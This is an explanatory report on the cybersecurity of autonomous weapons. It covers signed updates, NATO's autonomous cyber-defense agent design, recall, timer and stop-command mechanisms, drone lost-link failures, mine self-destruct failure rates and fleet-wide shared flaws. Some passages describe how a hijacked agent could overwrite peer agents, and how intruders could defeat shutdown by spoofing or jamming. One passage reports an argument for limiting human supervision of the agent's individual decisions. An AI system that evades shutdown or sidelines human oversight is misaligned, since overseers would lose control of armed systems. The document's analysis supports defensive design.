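3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.7 per cent

The improvement depends on keeping the keys independent, because three keys stored in the same safe, or held by one careless contractor, are little better than one.

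Uptane adapts the framework to cars, whose many small computers come from different suppliers. An image repository lists all approved software, signed with keys that stay offline. A director repository specifies which of those versions each vehicle should install, and its keys have to be online because it responds to each vehicle individually. A computer that performs the full check installs a file only if both repositories list it, so an attacker who takes over the director can choose among approved versions but cannot introduce a new one. Very simple components may check only the director's signature, which leaves them less protected.

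An attacker can save an old update that has a valid signature and a known flaw, then send it later. A version check prevents this by rejecting any version older than the one the vehicle has. But this rule conflicts with the fallback from copy B to copy A, because A is older. Designers can resolve this by letting the vehicle keep A until B passes its self-tests, and only then permanently raising the minimum version. Until that happens, an attacker who can make B fail its tests can keep the vehicle on the vulnerable copy.

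Long isolation causes other problems for these schemes. A note that expires after a day will always be out of date when the vehicle surfaces after a week. The software already running is unaffected, but the vehicle needs a fresh note before it can accept a patch. It also needs a trustworthy clock. If it takes the time from satellite navigation, a spoofer could set the clock back to make an expired note appear valid, or forward to make a valid one appear expired.

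The navy also has to tell the vehicle when a key is stolen. If an enemy steals enough keys in the second week and contacts the vehicle before the navy does, the vehicle will accept the enemy's software. However the keys are arranged, an enemy can also keep the flaw from being patched by jamming the satellite link for ten minutes every week.

### A defender that travels with the weapon

From 2016 to 2019, a NATO research group worked on software that would defend a platform from inside while it was cut off from communication. Kott, Théron and colleagues (2019) set out the design in *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent (AICA) Reference Architecture Release 2.0*, assuming that malware has already reached one or more computers on a vehicle, ship or drone, and that jamming or radio silence often prevents human experts from helping. Theron, Kott and colleagues (2018) had noted in *Towards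 an Active, Autonomous and Intelligent Cyber Defense of Military Systems* that an attack during a mission would need an immediate response, but engineers could fully analyse an isolated system's condition only when it was connected at base.

An agent in this sense is a program that observes its surroundings and acts on them to reach a goal. This one is supposed to find malware and destroy or weaken it. Unlike the programs that competed in DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge, it is not supposed to find and fix vulnerabilities. If it works, it shortens dwell time but leaves the exposure window open, so the next intruder can use the same flaw.

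The agent begins each decision cycle by collecting data from the computers, the network and its own programs, and comparing them with stored patterns of healthy and attacked systems. If it finds a suspicious pattern, a planning component draws up possible plans from a set of known responses, such as isolating a file, stopping a process or reinstalling a program. A selection component ranks the plans by resources needed, speed and risk, and removes steps that do not suit the situation. The agent then carries out the chosen plan and checks that each step finished and had the expected effect. If not, it adjusts the plan or starts again.

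The agent relies on four stores of data during this cycle: a model of the system and its likely threats, a history of the system's condition, a record of what different actions tend to cause, and the agent's goals. A learning component updates these stores from experience. When the link permits, another component exchanges information with agents on other computers or with a human controller. Planning takes time, and Kott (2023), in *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent*, suggests that in an emergency the agent may have to use simple rules that tie a condition directly to an action.

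Kott and colleagues illustrate the design with an imagined attack on a parked military vehicle. Infected maintenance equipment passes malware to the vehicle's management computer. The malware scans the network for the battle information system, and the agent on the first computer detects the scan and alerts the other agents. When the malware changes a configuration file on the second system, the agent there detects that the change was made outside a maintenance period and without permission. By the time the malware tries the communications system, a third agent has blocked configuration changes. The agents then isolate their systems and start diagnostics.

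The last part of the recovery matters most for an isolated weapon because it relies on a maintenance team. In the example, the vehicle stays in its camp throughout, and the agents alert the team. The investigation that follows uncovers the malware, and the agents examine the logs to find out how it got in. On patrol, the agents would have to finish the recovery without the team or continue the mission with some systems not working.

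The design does not specify how to divide the work among agents. Specialised agents could each perform one task, but losing any of them would interrupt the whole process. A master agent could direct simple helpers, but it would be a single point of failure. Putting a complete agent on every computer would let the system survive more damage, but the agents would have to coordinate, and malware could detect their messages. The designers want the agent to stay hidden because an intruder that finds it will probably try to disable it first.

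### What the tests have measured

The most detailed measurements come from a US Army laboratory and appear in *An Experimentation Infrastructure for Quantitative Measurements of Cyber Resilience* (2023). Ellis, Parker and colleagues connected real vehicle control units to a simulated six-wheeled military vehicle driving over simulated terrain. They imitated malware that prevents the engine's cooling fan from switching off. The fan uses about 50 horsepower, which reduces the torque available to the wheels by roughly a quarter. The defensive software monitored the engine temperature, waited to confirm that the anomaly persisted, and then reloaded the fan controller's firmware, which disabled the controller for 20 seconds.

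In two runs, recovery began 101 and 105 seconds after the attack first took effect. Over the affected periods, the vehicle's fuel efficiency fell by 10.76 and 11.42 per cent.

Kott, Weisman and Vandekerckhove (2023), in *Mathematical Modeling of Cyber Resilience*, provide an equation for such a contest. It covers a vehicle that can get no outside help:

d*F*/d*t* = (*F*ₙ − *F*)*B* − *FM*

Here *F* is how well the vehicle is functioning, *F*ₙ is its normal level, *M* is the strength of the malware and *B* is the strength of the defence. The malware reduces the remaining function, and the defence restores part of what is missing. If *M* and *B* stay constant, the vehicle settles at a fraction *B*/(*M* + *B*) of its normal level.

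For the first run, Ellis and colleagues estimated *M* at 0.008 and *B* at 0.048 per second, with the malware active only until the repair began. On these values, almost three quarters of the total loss comes from the 101 seconds of waiting and the rest from the recovery, so quicker detection would have helped more than a quicker repair. If the reload had failed to remove the malware, and the malware and the repair had both continued at the same strengths, the vehicle would have settled at about 86 per cent of normal. That may be acceptable for a fan, but target-selection software that was right only 86 per cent of the time would not be.

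*A Mission-Centric Cyber-Resilience Benchmark for Silent-Watch Operation of Electrified Ground-Platform Power Architectures* (2026) simulates "silent watch", in which a parked vehicle runs its equipment with the engine off. The vehicle lasted 45 minutes normally and 42.9 minutes under a half-hour attack on its power system. With a detector, which took five seconds to register the attack, and a fallback mode, it lasted the full 45 minutes again. The simulation included only one scripted attack, and a real intruder would be harder to counter.

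In *Exploring reinforcement learning for incident response in autonomous military vehicles*, Norwegian defence researchers Madsen, Grov and colleagues (2024) used a real military vehicle. It was the THeMIS, an Estonian tracked vehicle that Ukraine has received for evacuating casualties and clearing routes. The researchers trained an agent by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different actions and gradually favours those that earn the most points. A simulated attacker switched components such as the brake or the generator on or off, and the agent had to restore them so that the vehicle could reach its destination in time.

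The points were meant to discourage needless interference. The agent earned 1 point for each step in which the vehicle was driving, and another if it took no action in that step. It lost 10 points for any action it took while the vehicle was driving, and earned 50 for reaching the destination. The team set the destination 800 steps away and the limit at 1,800. With a 10 per cent chance of attack and three components to protect, the agents took about 1,600 steps on average. With six components they took about 1,750, close to the limit. Each average covers only three runs.

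The team then connected the agents to the real vehicle for two days. The agents got it moving again after attacks, but it jerked between accelerating and braking. Madsen and colleagues did not measure how well the vehicle met its mission objective, and they assumed throughout that something else had already detected the attack. The experiment is good evidence that an agent trained in a simple simulation can operate real military hardware, but it provides little evidence about whether the agent could defeat an intruder that hides or fights back.

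The same gap appears in AICAproto21, a prototype with several features of the NATO design. According to Kott, it responded to an indicated attack with a defensive action. Responding to a known attack is easier than detecting one, and an agent that misses nine intrusions in ten can't respond to most of them, however well it handles those it detects.

Measurements of any kind are rare. According to *Quantitative Resilience Modeling for Autonomous Cyber Defense* (2025), one of very few experimental studies in the field measured a truck's speed and fuel efficiency under attack, also on a simulated testbed. In 2024, *The Path To Autonomous Cyber Defense* reported that autonomous cyber agents were "still not used in practice". Britain, the United States and Canada have since agreed to work together on the technology. *Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks*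 (2025) describes a more realistic exercise, in which five agents each see only their own part of a network, get some false alarms and are not warned of some attacks. But the exercise covers computer networks, not machines with physical parts such as brakes or weapons.

Théron and Kott (2019), in *When Autonomous Intelligent Goodware will Fight Autonomous Intelligent Malware*, expected daily military use of autonomous cyber defense agents to be at least 10 to 15 years away, or 2029 to 2034 at the earliest. AI has advanced faster than most people expected in 2019, so the agents' reasoning may be ready sooner. Other obstacles depend less on progress in AI. The weapon has to power the agent's computer, and Kott (2018), in *Intelligent Autonomous Agents are Key to Cyber Defense*, ruled out sending the calculations to a larger computer elsewhere because the enemy would interfere with the link.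 Certification is also difficult, especially for an agent that learns during a mission and so differs somewhat from the program the testers approved. *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (2026) still lists realistic training environments, suitable rewards and sound evaluation as core challenges.

### More code, with more power

The NATO design requires an agent that can observe all relevant traffic and influence every computer it protects, including those in the sensors and actuators. An intruder who takes over the agent gets the same access. On the HACMS helicopter, by contrast, a small verified kernel gave each program as few permissions as possible. Kott accepts that the agent must be complex, that much can go wrong in complex software, and that making it highly reliable is difficult and expensive.

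Cooperating agents add another risk if they can overwrite one another. Kott and colleagues describe an imagined battle in which an agent decides that its neighbour is no longer trustworthy and replaces it with a copy of itself. A hijacked agent with that ability could overwrite healthy ones. The designers would allow copying only under strict conditions and suggest, among other safeguards, that several devices must approve it first, which is difficult when the devices cannot communicate.

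An appendix to the same report proposes that armed systems keep their weapons physically separate from anything the agent can control, which should prevent a hijacked agent from firing them directly. This separation is less useful on an autonomous weapon, where the recognition software determines what the weapon attacks. Letting the agent repair that software would also let an intruder who hijacked the agent corrupt it, but denying the agent access would leave one of the most dangerous parts of the weapon without an on-board defender.

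The agent could also disable a healthy weapon. Kott and colleagues say it might "break" the computer it is defending or delete important data. Even looking for an intruder can do damage. GAO reported that scanning some weapons caused parts of them to shut down, and that one test had to stop for safety reasons. Madsen and colleagues describe a vehicle whose light blinks strangely because malware is using it to leak data. Shutting down the computer that controls the light could also stop other parts of the vehicle and make it crash.

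False alarms accumulate on a long mission. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent checks the patrol vehicle once a minute and wrongly reports an intruder once in 100,000 checks. Six weeks contain 60,480 checks, so the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − e^(−0.6), or about 45 per cent. At the lower attack rate used earlier, the chance of a real compromise during the patrol was 11 per cent. So even an agent this accurate would be more likely to act against a healthy vehicle than to encounter a real intruder.

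How much this matters depends on what the agent does next. It should act only when

*pD* > *c*

where *p* is the probability that the system is compromised, *D* is the damage that the action would prevent and *c* is the cost of the action. Reloading a fan controller costs 20 seconds, so weak evidence is enough. Deleting the navigation software could lose the vehicle and needs much stronger evidence. Kott and colleagues argue that, in war, the risk of harm from the agent has to be weighed against the death and destruction that the enemy may cause if the agent does nothing. On an autonomous weapon, *D* also includes the people whom a compromised weapon might attack by mistake.

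Kott doubts that human supervision of the agent would help, even with a working communication link. People cannot follow events on a computer quickly enough, and someone who interrupts the agent halfway may make things worse, like a passenger who grabs the wheel of a self-driving car. Although the chapter describes the agent as "a robot that, by necessity, must be given a chain saw", Kott would rather have people set its goals, choose its training data and test it before deployment, then adjust its rules later without interfering in individual decisions.

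A much simpler form of self-repair can avoid having to decide when to act. A vehicle could restart every day from a clean copy of its software, stored in memory that nobody can alter at sea. This removes any intruder that exists only in working memory, even if it has not been detected. In the earlier worked example, the vehicle was compromised for an average of 2.4 days of a six-week patrol. If every intruder lasted only until the next daily restart, that average would fall to about an hour and a half. The restart adds little code and no new authority over the other computers.

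Restarting the vehicle leaves the flaw in place. If the intruder came in through a malformed chart file that is still in storage, the vehicle will load it again after every restart. The designers would also have to erase or recheck stored data, but a vehicle that erases its charts every day cannot keep the ones it received at sea.

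## Can a compromised weapon be recalled or shut down?

When a weapon cannot receive a patch or clean its own software, its operators can only try to stop it. If it is out of contact, they depend on mechanisms its makers fitted before launch, which must work even when an intruder controls the main computer.

The harm a failing weapon does depends partly on how long it keeps running. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, defines a system's damage potential as the damage it could do before a person takes corrective action. At worst, an autonomous weapon could keep attacking the wrong targets until it ran out of ammunition.

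### Six ways to stop a weapon

The table assumes that an intruder controls the weapon's main computer but has not altered its hardware.

| Means | Does it need contact? | Could the intruder disable it? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote stop command | Yes | Yes, unless a separate receiver and switch carry it out | An enemy can jam it or try to forge it |
| Programmed return | No | Yes | Depends on navigation, and brings the weapon back towards its own side |
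| Geographic limit | No | Yes, unless separate hardware enforces it | False satellite signals can make the weapon appear to be inside its area |
| Timer | No | Only if the main computer can reset it | Gives no protection until it runs out |
| Exhausted power | No | No, but the intruder may be able to make the power last longer | May take months, and may never happen if the vehicle recharges from sunlight |
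| Self-destruction | Only if an operator has to trigger it | Yes, if the main computer controls the detonator | May fail to explode, or explode near people |

Drones that lose their communication link are usually programmed to return. This is better suited to a radio failure than to compromised software, because a compromised weapon may not come back, and if it does, it carries its warhead towards the people who launched it. An enemy can also exploit a predictable return flight, as Iran claims to have done with the RQ-170.

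The US directive on autonomy in weapons relies on both time limits and geographic limits. Time limits have an advantage because a timer with its own clock needs no outside information. To enforce a geographic limit, a weapon must determine its position, and an enemy with a transmitter can make it calculate a false one.

### What "safe" means

Cutting the power makes a parked vehicle harmless, but it makes an aircraft in flight fall on whatever is below. In March 2012 a Fire Scout, a crewless US Navy helicopter, could not lock on to the beacon meant to guide it back to its ship off West Africa. After several approaches it was down to its minimum fuel, so it moved a safe distance from the ship and ditched in the sea, according to sUAS News (2012). The ship's crew recovered it relatively intact. For a drone to ditch in a suitable place while out of contact, that place must be programmed before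 take-off. A US Air Force procedure for the Shadow, a surveillance drone, therefore names a "Lost-Link Holding and Ditch Point", where the drone waits for its operators to restore communications. If the aircraft is armed, its warhead must also be made harmless, or it could still be live after a gentle landing.

A mine stays where it is, so it is safe once a nearby person, vehicle or ship can no longer set it off. If it blows itself up, nothing remains to clear, but the explosion may injure somebody. If its battery runs down, nobody gets hurt at that moment, but the explosive stays in the ground or on the seabed.

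An underwater vehicle that stops must either float to the surface or sink. Its designers can make it float by holding a weight in place with an electromagnet, which drops the weight if power is lost. The navy can then collect the vehicle, but a ship may hit it first, or an enemy may pick it up and extract its software and keys. If the vehicle floods and sinks, it no longer endangers ships on the surface, but divers could still reach it in a shallow strait. In either case, the vehicle should disarm its warhead and erase its keys before it surfaces or sinks.

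### The Fire Scout that did not turn back

Lost-link behaviour can fail without an attack. On 2 August 2010, the US Navy was testing another Fire Scout, an MQ-8B with a maximum weight of about 1.4 tonnes, from Patuxent River in Maryland. Its operators lost the link about 75 minutes after take-off, according to FlightGlobal (2010). The helicopter's program should have brought it back to the airfield immediately, but a Navy spokesman told The New York Times that this "did not happen as planned" (quoted in AVweb, *Helicopter Drone Busts Washington Airspace*).

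The helicopter instead flew 23 miles (37 kilometres) north-west and entered the restricted airspace around Washington before turning back about 40 miles from the city. Defense Update's *Runaway FireScout Roams over Washington* (2010) says it was out of control for 20 minutes, while ASIS International's *The Trouble with UAVs* (2011) says roughly 30 and adds that the helicopter was apparently unarmed.

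The Navy blamed a "software anomaly" that let the aircraft ignore its programmed procedures. The Register's *ROBOT KILL-CHOPPER GOES ROGUE above Washington DC!* (2010) tentatively attributes the failure to a command that reached the helicopter just as it was about to start its lost-link routine and made it abandon the routine. If that is right, the fault was a race condition, in which the result depends on which of two events happens first. Testers can easily miss such faults because the two events must happen at almost the same moment. The Navy's MQ-8Bs had already flown for more than 1,000 hours when this incident occurred. An enemy who switched a jammer on and off near a weapon would probably create such coincidences much more often than ordinary flying does.

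The operators restored the link by switching to another ground control station, then landed the helicopter at nearby Webster Field. This recovery depended on nobody jamming the radio channel. The Navy restricted further flights and wrote a correction. The Register also describes an MQ-9 Reaper, a type of drone that can carry weapons, that failed to follow its safety procedures over Afghanistan. Its operators never regained control, and a crewed American fighter shot it down before it could cross the border.

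Both cases are good evidence that a lost-link program, like other software, can fail when operators need it, even without an intruder. They were accidents with ordinary drones, so they can't be used to estimate how often hackers succeed.

### Should silence trigger a shutdown?

Designers of an autonomous weapon have to decide what it should do if its software works but its communication link is never restored. If the weapon shuts down when it loses contact, an enemy can disable it with a jammer, but without that shutdown rule, a compromised weapon keeps operating.

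The choice depends on three quantities. Let *q* be the chance that a silent weapon is compromised, *V* the value of letting it continue if it is healthy, and *H* the harm it will do on average if it is compromised. If shutting it down is worth nothing either way, continuing pays only if

(1 − *q*)*V* > *qH*

At *q* = 1 per cent, this becomes 0.99*V* > 0.01*H*, so continuing is worthwhile only if the harm is less than 99 times the value. At 10 per cent, the harm must be less than 9 times the value, and at 50 per cent it must be less than the value.

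Suppose that finishing the patrol is worth $5 million to the navy in the earlier examples. If there is a 1 per cent chance that its silent underwater vehicle is compromised, the navy should let it continue if a compromised vehicle would do less than $495 million of harm. An unarmed vehicle that maps the seabed would almost certainly pass this test, but one with torpedoes in a strait full of passenger ferries might not.

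Shutdown usually involves some loss as well. If it means losing a vehicle worth *L*, and *H* already includes the loss of the vehicle when it is compromised, continuing is better when (1 − *q*)*V* + *L* > *qH*. If *L* equals *V* and *q* is 1 per cent, the limit on *H* rises from 99 to 199 times *V*. An expensive vehicle therefore gives its owners a reason to tolerate more danger to other people, unless they count that danger fully in *H*.

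The same reasoning can set the length of a timer. If usable attacks arrive at an average rate λ and the weapon was clean at its last contact, the chance that it is compromised after a silence of length *t* is 1 − e^(−λ*t*). Putting this in place of *q* in the first inequality and solving for *t* gives

*t* < (1/λ) ln(1 + *V*/*H*)

If *H* is 99 times *V*, the limit is half a week at the invented rate of 0.02 attacks a week used earlier, and about eight hours at 0.2 attacks a week. If *H* is only nine times *V*, the limit at the lower rate is more than five weeks.

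A limit of half a week would disarm the patrol vehicle before each contact, because it surfaces only once a week. The navy would have to either send it out unarmed or bring it up every three days, which would give an enemy more chances to find it. A longer limit makes it only slightly harder for an enemy to trigger the shutdown by jamming. The enemy has to block one ten-minute contact if the vehicle shuts down after eight days of silence, and two in a row if it shuts down after fifteen.

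A rule that shuts a weapon down whenever it loses contact is even harder to use on a battlefield. Jamming is common in Ukraine, and drone makers added autonomy so that their drones could keep operating through it. A drone that followed the rule would stop when jamming cut its link.

A middle option is for the weapon to keep moving but hold its fire. The patrol vehicle could continue to map the strait and report later, so the navy would lose only part of *V* while removing most of *H*. This option is of little use for a loitering munition, because almost all its value lies in the attack. The rule also protects no one if it exists only in software that an intruder can change.

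### Why *q* is hard to know

No armed force has published how many of its weapons an enemy has compromised, and armed forces may not know. Vignard asks how operators could tell that an isolated weapon was still uncompromised, which is also a question about *q*, but the paper leaves it open. Tests such as the American ones described earlier measure how easily authorized professionals can get into a weapon, not how often an enemy does.

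Silence is some evidence of a compromise, but its strength depends on how often healthy weapons fall silent. Suppose that one weapon in 1,000 is compromised and that intruders always cut the link. If jamming and terrain cut off one healthy weapon in five, then *q* is

0.001 / (0.001 + 0.999 × 0.2) ≈ 0.5 per cent

In quiet waters, where a healthy weapon loses contact on only one mission in 500, *q* would be about 33 per cent. The two cases need different rules, even though the weapon and the attacker are the same. An enemy who jams widely also makes each silent weapon look less suspicious.

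An intruder trying to avoid detection might leave the communication link working and make everything look normal, as Stuxnet did. Loss of contact would then not be evidence that a weapon had been compromised, and a rule that shut down weapons when they lost contact would mostly stop uncompromised ones.

An enemy who knows the rule can also adapt to it. If weapons carry on after losing contact, hijacking one becomes more valuable and jamming less so. If they shut down, a cheap jammer is enough to stop them. A navy's figure for *q* under one rule may therefore be wrong once it adopts the other.

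### What the mine treaties require

Governments have faced a simpler version of this problem with mines for more than a century. A mine remains dangerous after its owners lose control of it, and they usually cannot send it a message. At least 6,929 people were killed or injured in 2025, the highest annual total since 2020, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026).

The 1907 Hague convention on submarine mines, as published by the US State Department, requires unanchored contact mines to become harmless within an hour after whoever laid them no longer controls them. Anchored mines must become harmless as soon as they break loose, and torpedoes once they have missed their target. The rule makes no exception for a mine that might still hit an enemy ship. In the terms used above, the governments assumed that after an hour the harm from a drifting mine outweighed its remaining value.

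The convention has serious limits as a precedent. It applied only if every country in a war had joined it, and countries that did not yet own suitable mines promised only to convert theirs as soon as possible. The article *1907 Hague Convention VIII* concludes that the convention has never strictly applied in any war since. It also covers only mines that explode on contact, not modern ones that react to a ship's noise or magnetic field. The article still finds that the convention has influenced customary law, which binds states because they generally follow it as law.

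A later treaty, *Protocol II as Amended on 3 May 1996*, sets numerical limits for mines on land. It defines three ways for a munition to stop being a threat:

- Self-destruction means that an automatic mechanism destroys it.
- Self-neutralisation means that an automatic mechanism makes it inoperable.
- Self-deactivation means that it becomes inoperable because an essential component, such as a battery, irreversibly runs out.

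Anti-personnel mines that aircraft or artillery scatter from a distance must have a self-destruct feature, with self-deactivation as a back-up. No more than 10 per cent of activated mines may fail to self-destruct within 30 days. Together, the two features must ensure that no more than one in 1,000 still works as a mine after 120 days. If the features fail independently, and self-destruction fails as often as the treaty allows, self-deactivation may fail in no more than one case in a hundred (0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001).

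The protocol requires similar features on scattered anti-vehicle mines only "to the extent feasible", and it does not apply to anti-ship mines. Neither treaty was written for crewless submarines that search for their own targets. The 1907 rule on torpedoes comes closest to covering them, but it takes effect when a torpedo has missed, and a vehicle that can search for weeks has no obvious point at which it counts as having missed.

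### How often the mechanisms fail

American self-destructing mines provide the best public evidence on failure rates, although the figures differ widely. Most of these mines explode after 4 hours, 48 hours or 15 days, depending on the setting, and their batteries should run out within 120 days. GAO's *Military Operations* (2002) reports the Pentagon's claim that self-destruction works 99.99 per cent of the time. Almost 67,000 proving-ground tests over 14 years left no live mines.

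US forces reported scattering about 118,000 of these mines in the 1991 Gulf War. At the claimed rate, about 12 should have failed to explode, but a contractor clearing one of seven sectors of Kuwait reported finding 1,977 unexploded mines, or 1.7 per cent of all those used.

The Department of Defense replied that GAO's report made assertions and speculations "not based on fact". It had some grounds for doubting the contractor's count, which included 746 anti-tank mines of one type, when US forces said they had fired only 432 of that type. But without those 746, the contractor still found 1,231 mines, about a hundred times the expected number. Some officials suggested that US forces might have used many thousands more mines than they recorded. At a failure rate of one in 10,000, US forces would have had to use about 12 million mines to leave 1,231 behind, and they had taken only 2.2 million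 to the region.

Other military sources also suggest a higher rate. A 1998 Army field manual states that 2 to 5 per cent of scattered mines fail to self-destruct as intended. In a July 2000 study, one artillery-fired anti-tank mine had a dud rate of over 7 per cent with its short timer and over 10 per cent with its long one. In tests of another system, Volcano, 66 of 564 mines failed, but only one was a dud that could still explode. Six detonated early and one detonated late.

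Human Rights Watch, which campaigns against mines, cites a much worse figure from court documents, which put hazardous duds at 40 per cent of the anti-personnel mines in one American system, the Modular Pack Mine System. Production ended in 1993 amid lawsuits, so the figure may reflect that troubled programme more than the technology. A more general problem, according to the same account, is that scientists could not build a device that tested the self-destruct mechanism in every mine with complete accuracy.

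The results disagree partly because they count different things. A mine that fails to self-destruct on time may still have a dead battery, which makes it a dud that no longer works as a mine. The proving-ground result covers self-destruction and the battery running down together, while the contractor's count mainly shows failures to self-destruct. The contractor's finds therefore do not prove that the mines exceeded the protocol's limit of one in 1,000, which was set after 1991.

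A dead battery does not make the explosive harmless, however. The contractor's staff said they had seen what they thought were American mines explode more than a year after the war with no apparent trigger, perhaps because of the desert heat. For mines with a maximum setting of 15 days, bomb-disposal teams wait 22 days before approaching.

Field manuals warn that these mines become less reliable on sand, snow, vegetation and slopes, which a proving ground may not reproduce. Makers of an autonomous weapon should likewise expect its shutdown timer to be less reliable after six weeks in salt water than on a test bench. The mine figures are still relevant. Mine Action Review's *Clearing the Mines 2025* (2025) reports that the United States announced two transfers of self-destructing anti-personnel mines to Ukraine in late 2024, and it considers Ukraine's acquisition of them a serious violation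 of the separate treaty that bans such mines.

### A timer that the computer cannot reset

The mines' timers failed for physical reasons; malware was not a concern. An autonomous weapon needs a timer that withstands both physical faults and malware. Its makers can give the timer its own clock and battery and wire it into the warhead's firing circuit, with no data connection to the main computer. A technician sets the timer by hand before launch, so malware cannot change the setting even if it reaches every program on board.

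How the timer acts matters as much as its separation. A self-destruct device must act when time runs out, so if it breaks, the weapon stays dangerous. A better timer holds the firing circuit closed only while it is running, so the circuit opens when time runs out or if the timer breaks or loses power. Most faults then make the mission fail instead of leaving a live warhead at sea. The timer should disconnect only the warhead, so that an aircraft can still steer and land.

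As with mines, a back-up can help if the timer fails. The makers could give the firing circuit its own battery, sized to run out two weeks after the planned end of the patrol. If the timer failed 5 per cent of the time, the top of the field manual's range, and the battery back-up failed 1 per cent of the time, both would fail on about one vehicle in 2,000, provided the causes were independent. But cold water that slows the clock may also make the battery last longer, and one careless supplier may have made both parts.

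A timer that starts at launch disables the warhead after a fixed period, whether or not the weapon has been compromised. If a storm delays the patrol vehicle by a week, it returns with its warhead disabled, and if an intruder takes over on the second day, the warhead stays live for most of six weeks. A timer that counts from the last contact limits the danger better, but it needs a message to reset it. That message should carry a signature that the main computer cannot produce, so that an intruder could block the message but not forge one.

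Physical separation does not protect against a supplier who deliberately builds a faulty timer or a technician who sets it to ten years. Even with its warhead disconnected, a vehicle is heavy and has a motor, so an intruder could still steer it into a ship.

### Real and forged stop commands

If a radio signal can still reach the weapon, a stop command works faster than any timer. The command should go to a small separate receiver connected to the same switch in the firing circuit, because a compromised main computer might ignore it. But an enemy who forged the command could disarm a whole fleet, so the receiver must check where the command came from.

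One simple design needs very little software. Before launch, the navy picks a random number *s* and stores only its hash, *H*(*s*), in the receiver, where *H* is the hash function described earlier, not the harm. To stop the vehicle, the navy transmits *s*. The receiver hashes any number it receives and opens the circuit if the result matches. An enemy who dismantled a captured vehicle would find *H*(*s*) but would have no practical way to work out *s* from it. With 128 binary digits, *s* has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, and a computer testing a trillion a second would need around ten billion billion years to try them all.

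Each vehicle needs a new number for each mission. An enemy who records a genuine stop command then can't reuse it, because it has already stopped the only vehicle it works on. The enemy would instead have to steal the list of numbers or recruit somebody who has access to it. The navy can make that harder by splitting each number between two officers, but this slows the response when a weapon has gone wrong.

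Authentication doesn't prevent jamming, and a stop command won't work if jamming blocks it. The navy could instead design the weapon to stop unless it regularly receives signed permission to continue. This would make it harder for a hijacker to keep the weapon running by blocking communications, but it would also let an enemy stop a working weapon by jamming the permission signal.

Authentication also doesn't prevent mistakes by people authorised to send the command. There is no well-documented public case of an enemy stopping a military weapon with a forged command, but one crew nearly destroyed its own aircraft by accident. According to a Pentagon test report quoted by UAS Vision, the space bar on a Fire Scout control station aboard the USS Halyburton suddenly began to act as the enter key, and an operator's headset cord touched it and started the helicopter's self-destruct countdown. A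 signature check would have accepted that command because it came from an authorised station. Requiring a second, deliberate action by the operator, such as turning a key, would have been a better safeguard.

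## What follows if every weapon of a type shares the same flaw?

If every weapon of a type runs the same software, an exploit that works on one of them will probably work on all of them. Sharing software doesn't necessarily raise the average number of weapons an enemy compromises, but it creates a chance of losing the whole fleet at once.

In an example with invented numbers, each of 100 weapons has a 1 per cent chance of being compromised during a year. If these risks are independent, the enemy compromises one weapon on average, and the chance of ten or more is about one in 13 million. If instead all 100 weapons share one flaw, and the enemy has a 1 per cent chance of finding and using it during the year, the average is still one weapon (0.01 × 100), but the enemy compromises either none of them or all of them. The table also includes a fleet with five separately written programs, each installed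 on 20 weapons and each with its own 1 per cent risk.

| Fleet of 100 weapons | Average compromised | Chance of none | Chance of 20 or more | Chance of all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent risks | 1 | 37% | Practically zero | Practically zero |
| Five programs, 20 weapons each | 1 | 95% | 5% | 1 in 10 billion |
| One shared flaw | 1 | 99% | 1% | 1% |

The fleet with one shared flaw is the most likely to get through a year without a compromise, so a clean record is weak evidence that it is safe. It would have a 95 per cent chance of five clean years, whereas a fleet with independent risks would almost certainly have at least one compromise to learn from in that time. Even if the annual risk from the shared flaw were really 10 per cent, the chance of five clean years would be 59 per cent.

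### Varied or common software

Vignard describes a balance between varied software, which limits the damage from any one flaw, and common standards, which help weapons work together. How much variety helps depends on how many weapons a mission needs. Suppose a fleet has 100 weapons, and an enemy has an independent 1 per cent chance of breaking each program the fleet uses. If the mission needs at least 80 weapons, a fleet with one program fails 1 per cent of the time. A fleet split evenly among five programs fails about 0.1 per cent of the time, because the enemy has to break two of them. If the mission needs 90 weapons, breaking any one program is enough, and the five-program fleet fails 4.9 per cent of the time.

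These figures assume that the five programs have nothing in common. In practice they may contain the same encryption library or run on the same chip. If a shared component carries a 0.5 per cent risk of its own, the chance of losing all 100 weapons rises from one in 10 billion to at least one in 200.

Varying the software also takes more money and attention, because five programs need five sets of tests and five patches. If each program gets less testing and its risk of compromise rises from 1 to 3 per cent, the average number of compromised weapons triples.

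Different programs can also react to each other in ways that nobody planned. Vignard gives the example of two online booksellers whose automatic pricing programs kept responding to each other until the price of a biology textbook that normally sold for under $40 passed $23 million. Weapons from different suppliers could also interact unexpectedly and fire on their own side, and an enemy might set off such a reaction deliberately. Testing every combination beforehand is difficult, slow and expensive.

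### Malware that passes from one machine to the next

An attacker who finds a shared flaw still has to deliver the exploit to each weapon, unless the malware can copy itself from one to another. The best public evidence that malware could spread this way comes from commercial robots.

In September 2025 the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre published a flaw in two robot dog models and two humanoid models made by the Chinese company Unitree. The flaw was in the Bluetooth connection that owners use to set up Wi-Fi, and it let an attacker within range take complete control of a robot, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025). The researchers called it "wormable", meaning that an infected robot could find and infect others nearby without human help. Their published demonstration only made a robot restart.

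Unitree's robot dogs and humanoids had the same flaw because all Unitree models use firmware descended from one body of code, according to *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), the entry on the flaw by INCIBE, Spain's cybersecurity agency. Unitree was not unusually careless for its industry. Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, call the security design of its G1 humanoid the most mature they had observed in commercial robotics, although they found that the robot was sending sensor data to outside servers every five minutes without its operator's knowledge.

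The repair was slow even though owners could reach their robots. AHA!'s *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), a disclosure by a security research group, records that the first report went to Unitree in May and that the company indicated in July that a fix might take years. Unitree announced on 29 September that it had completed most of the fixes, but AHA! confirmed on 7 October that recent updates had not removed this flaw.

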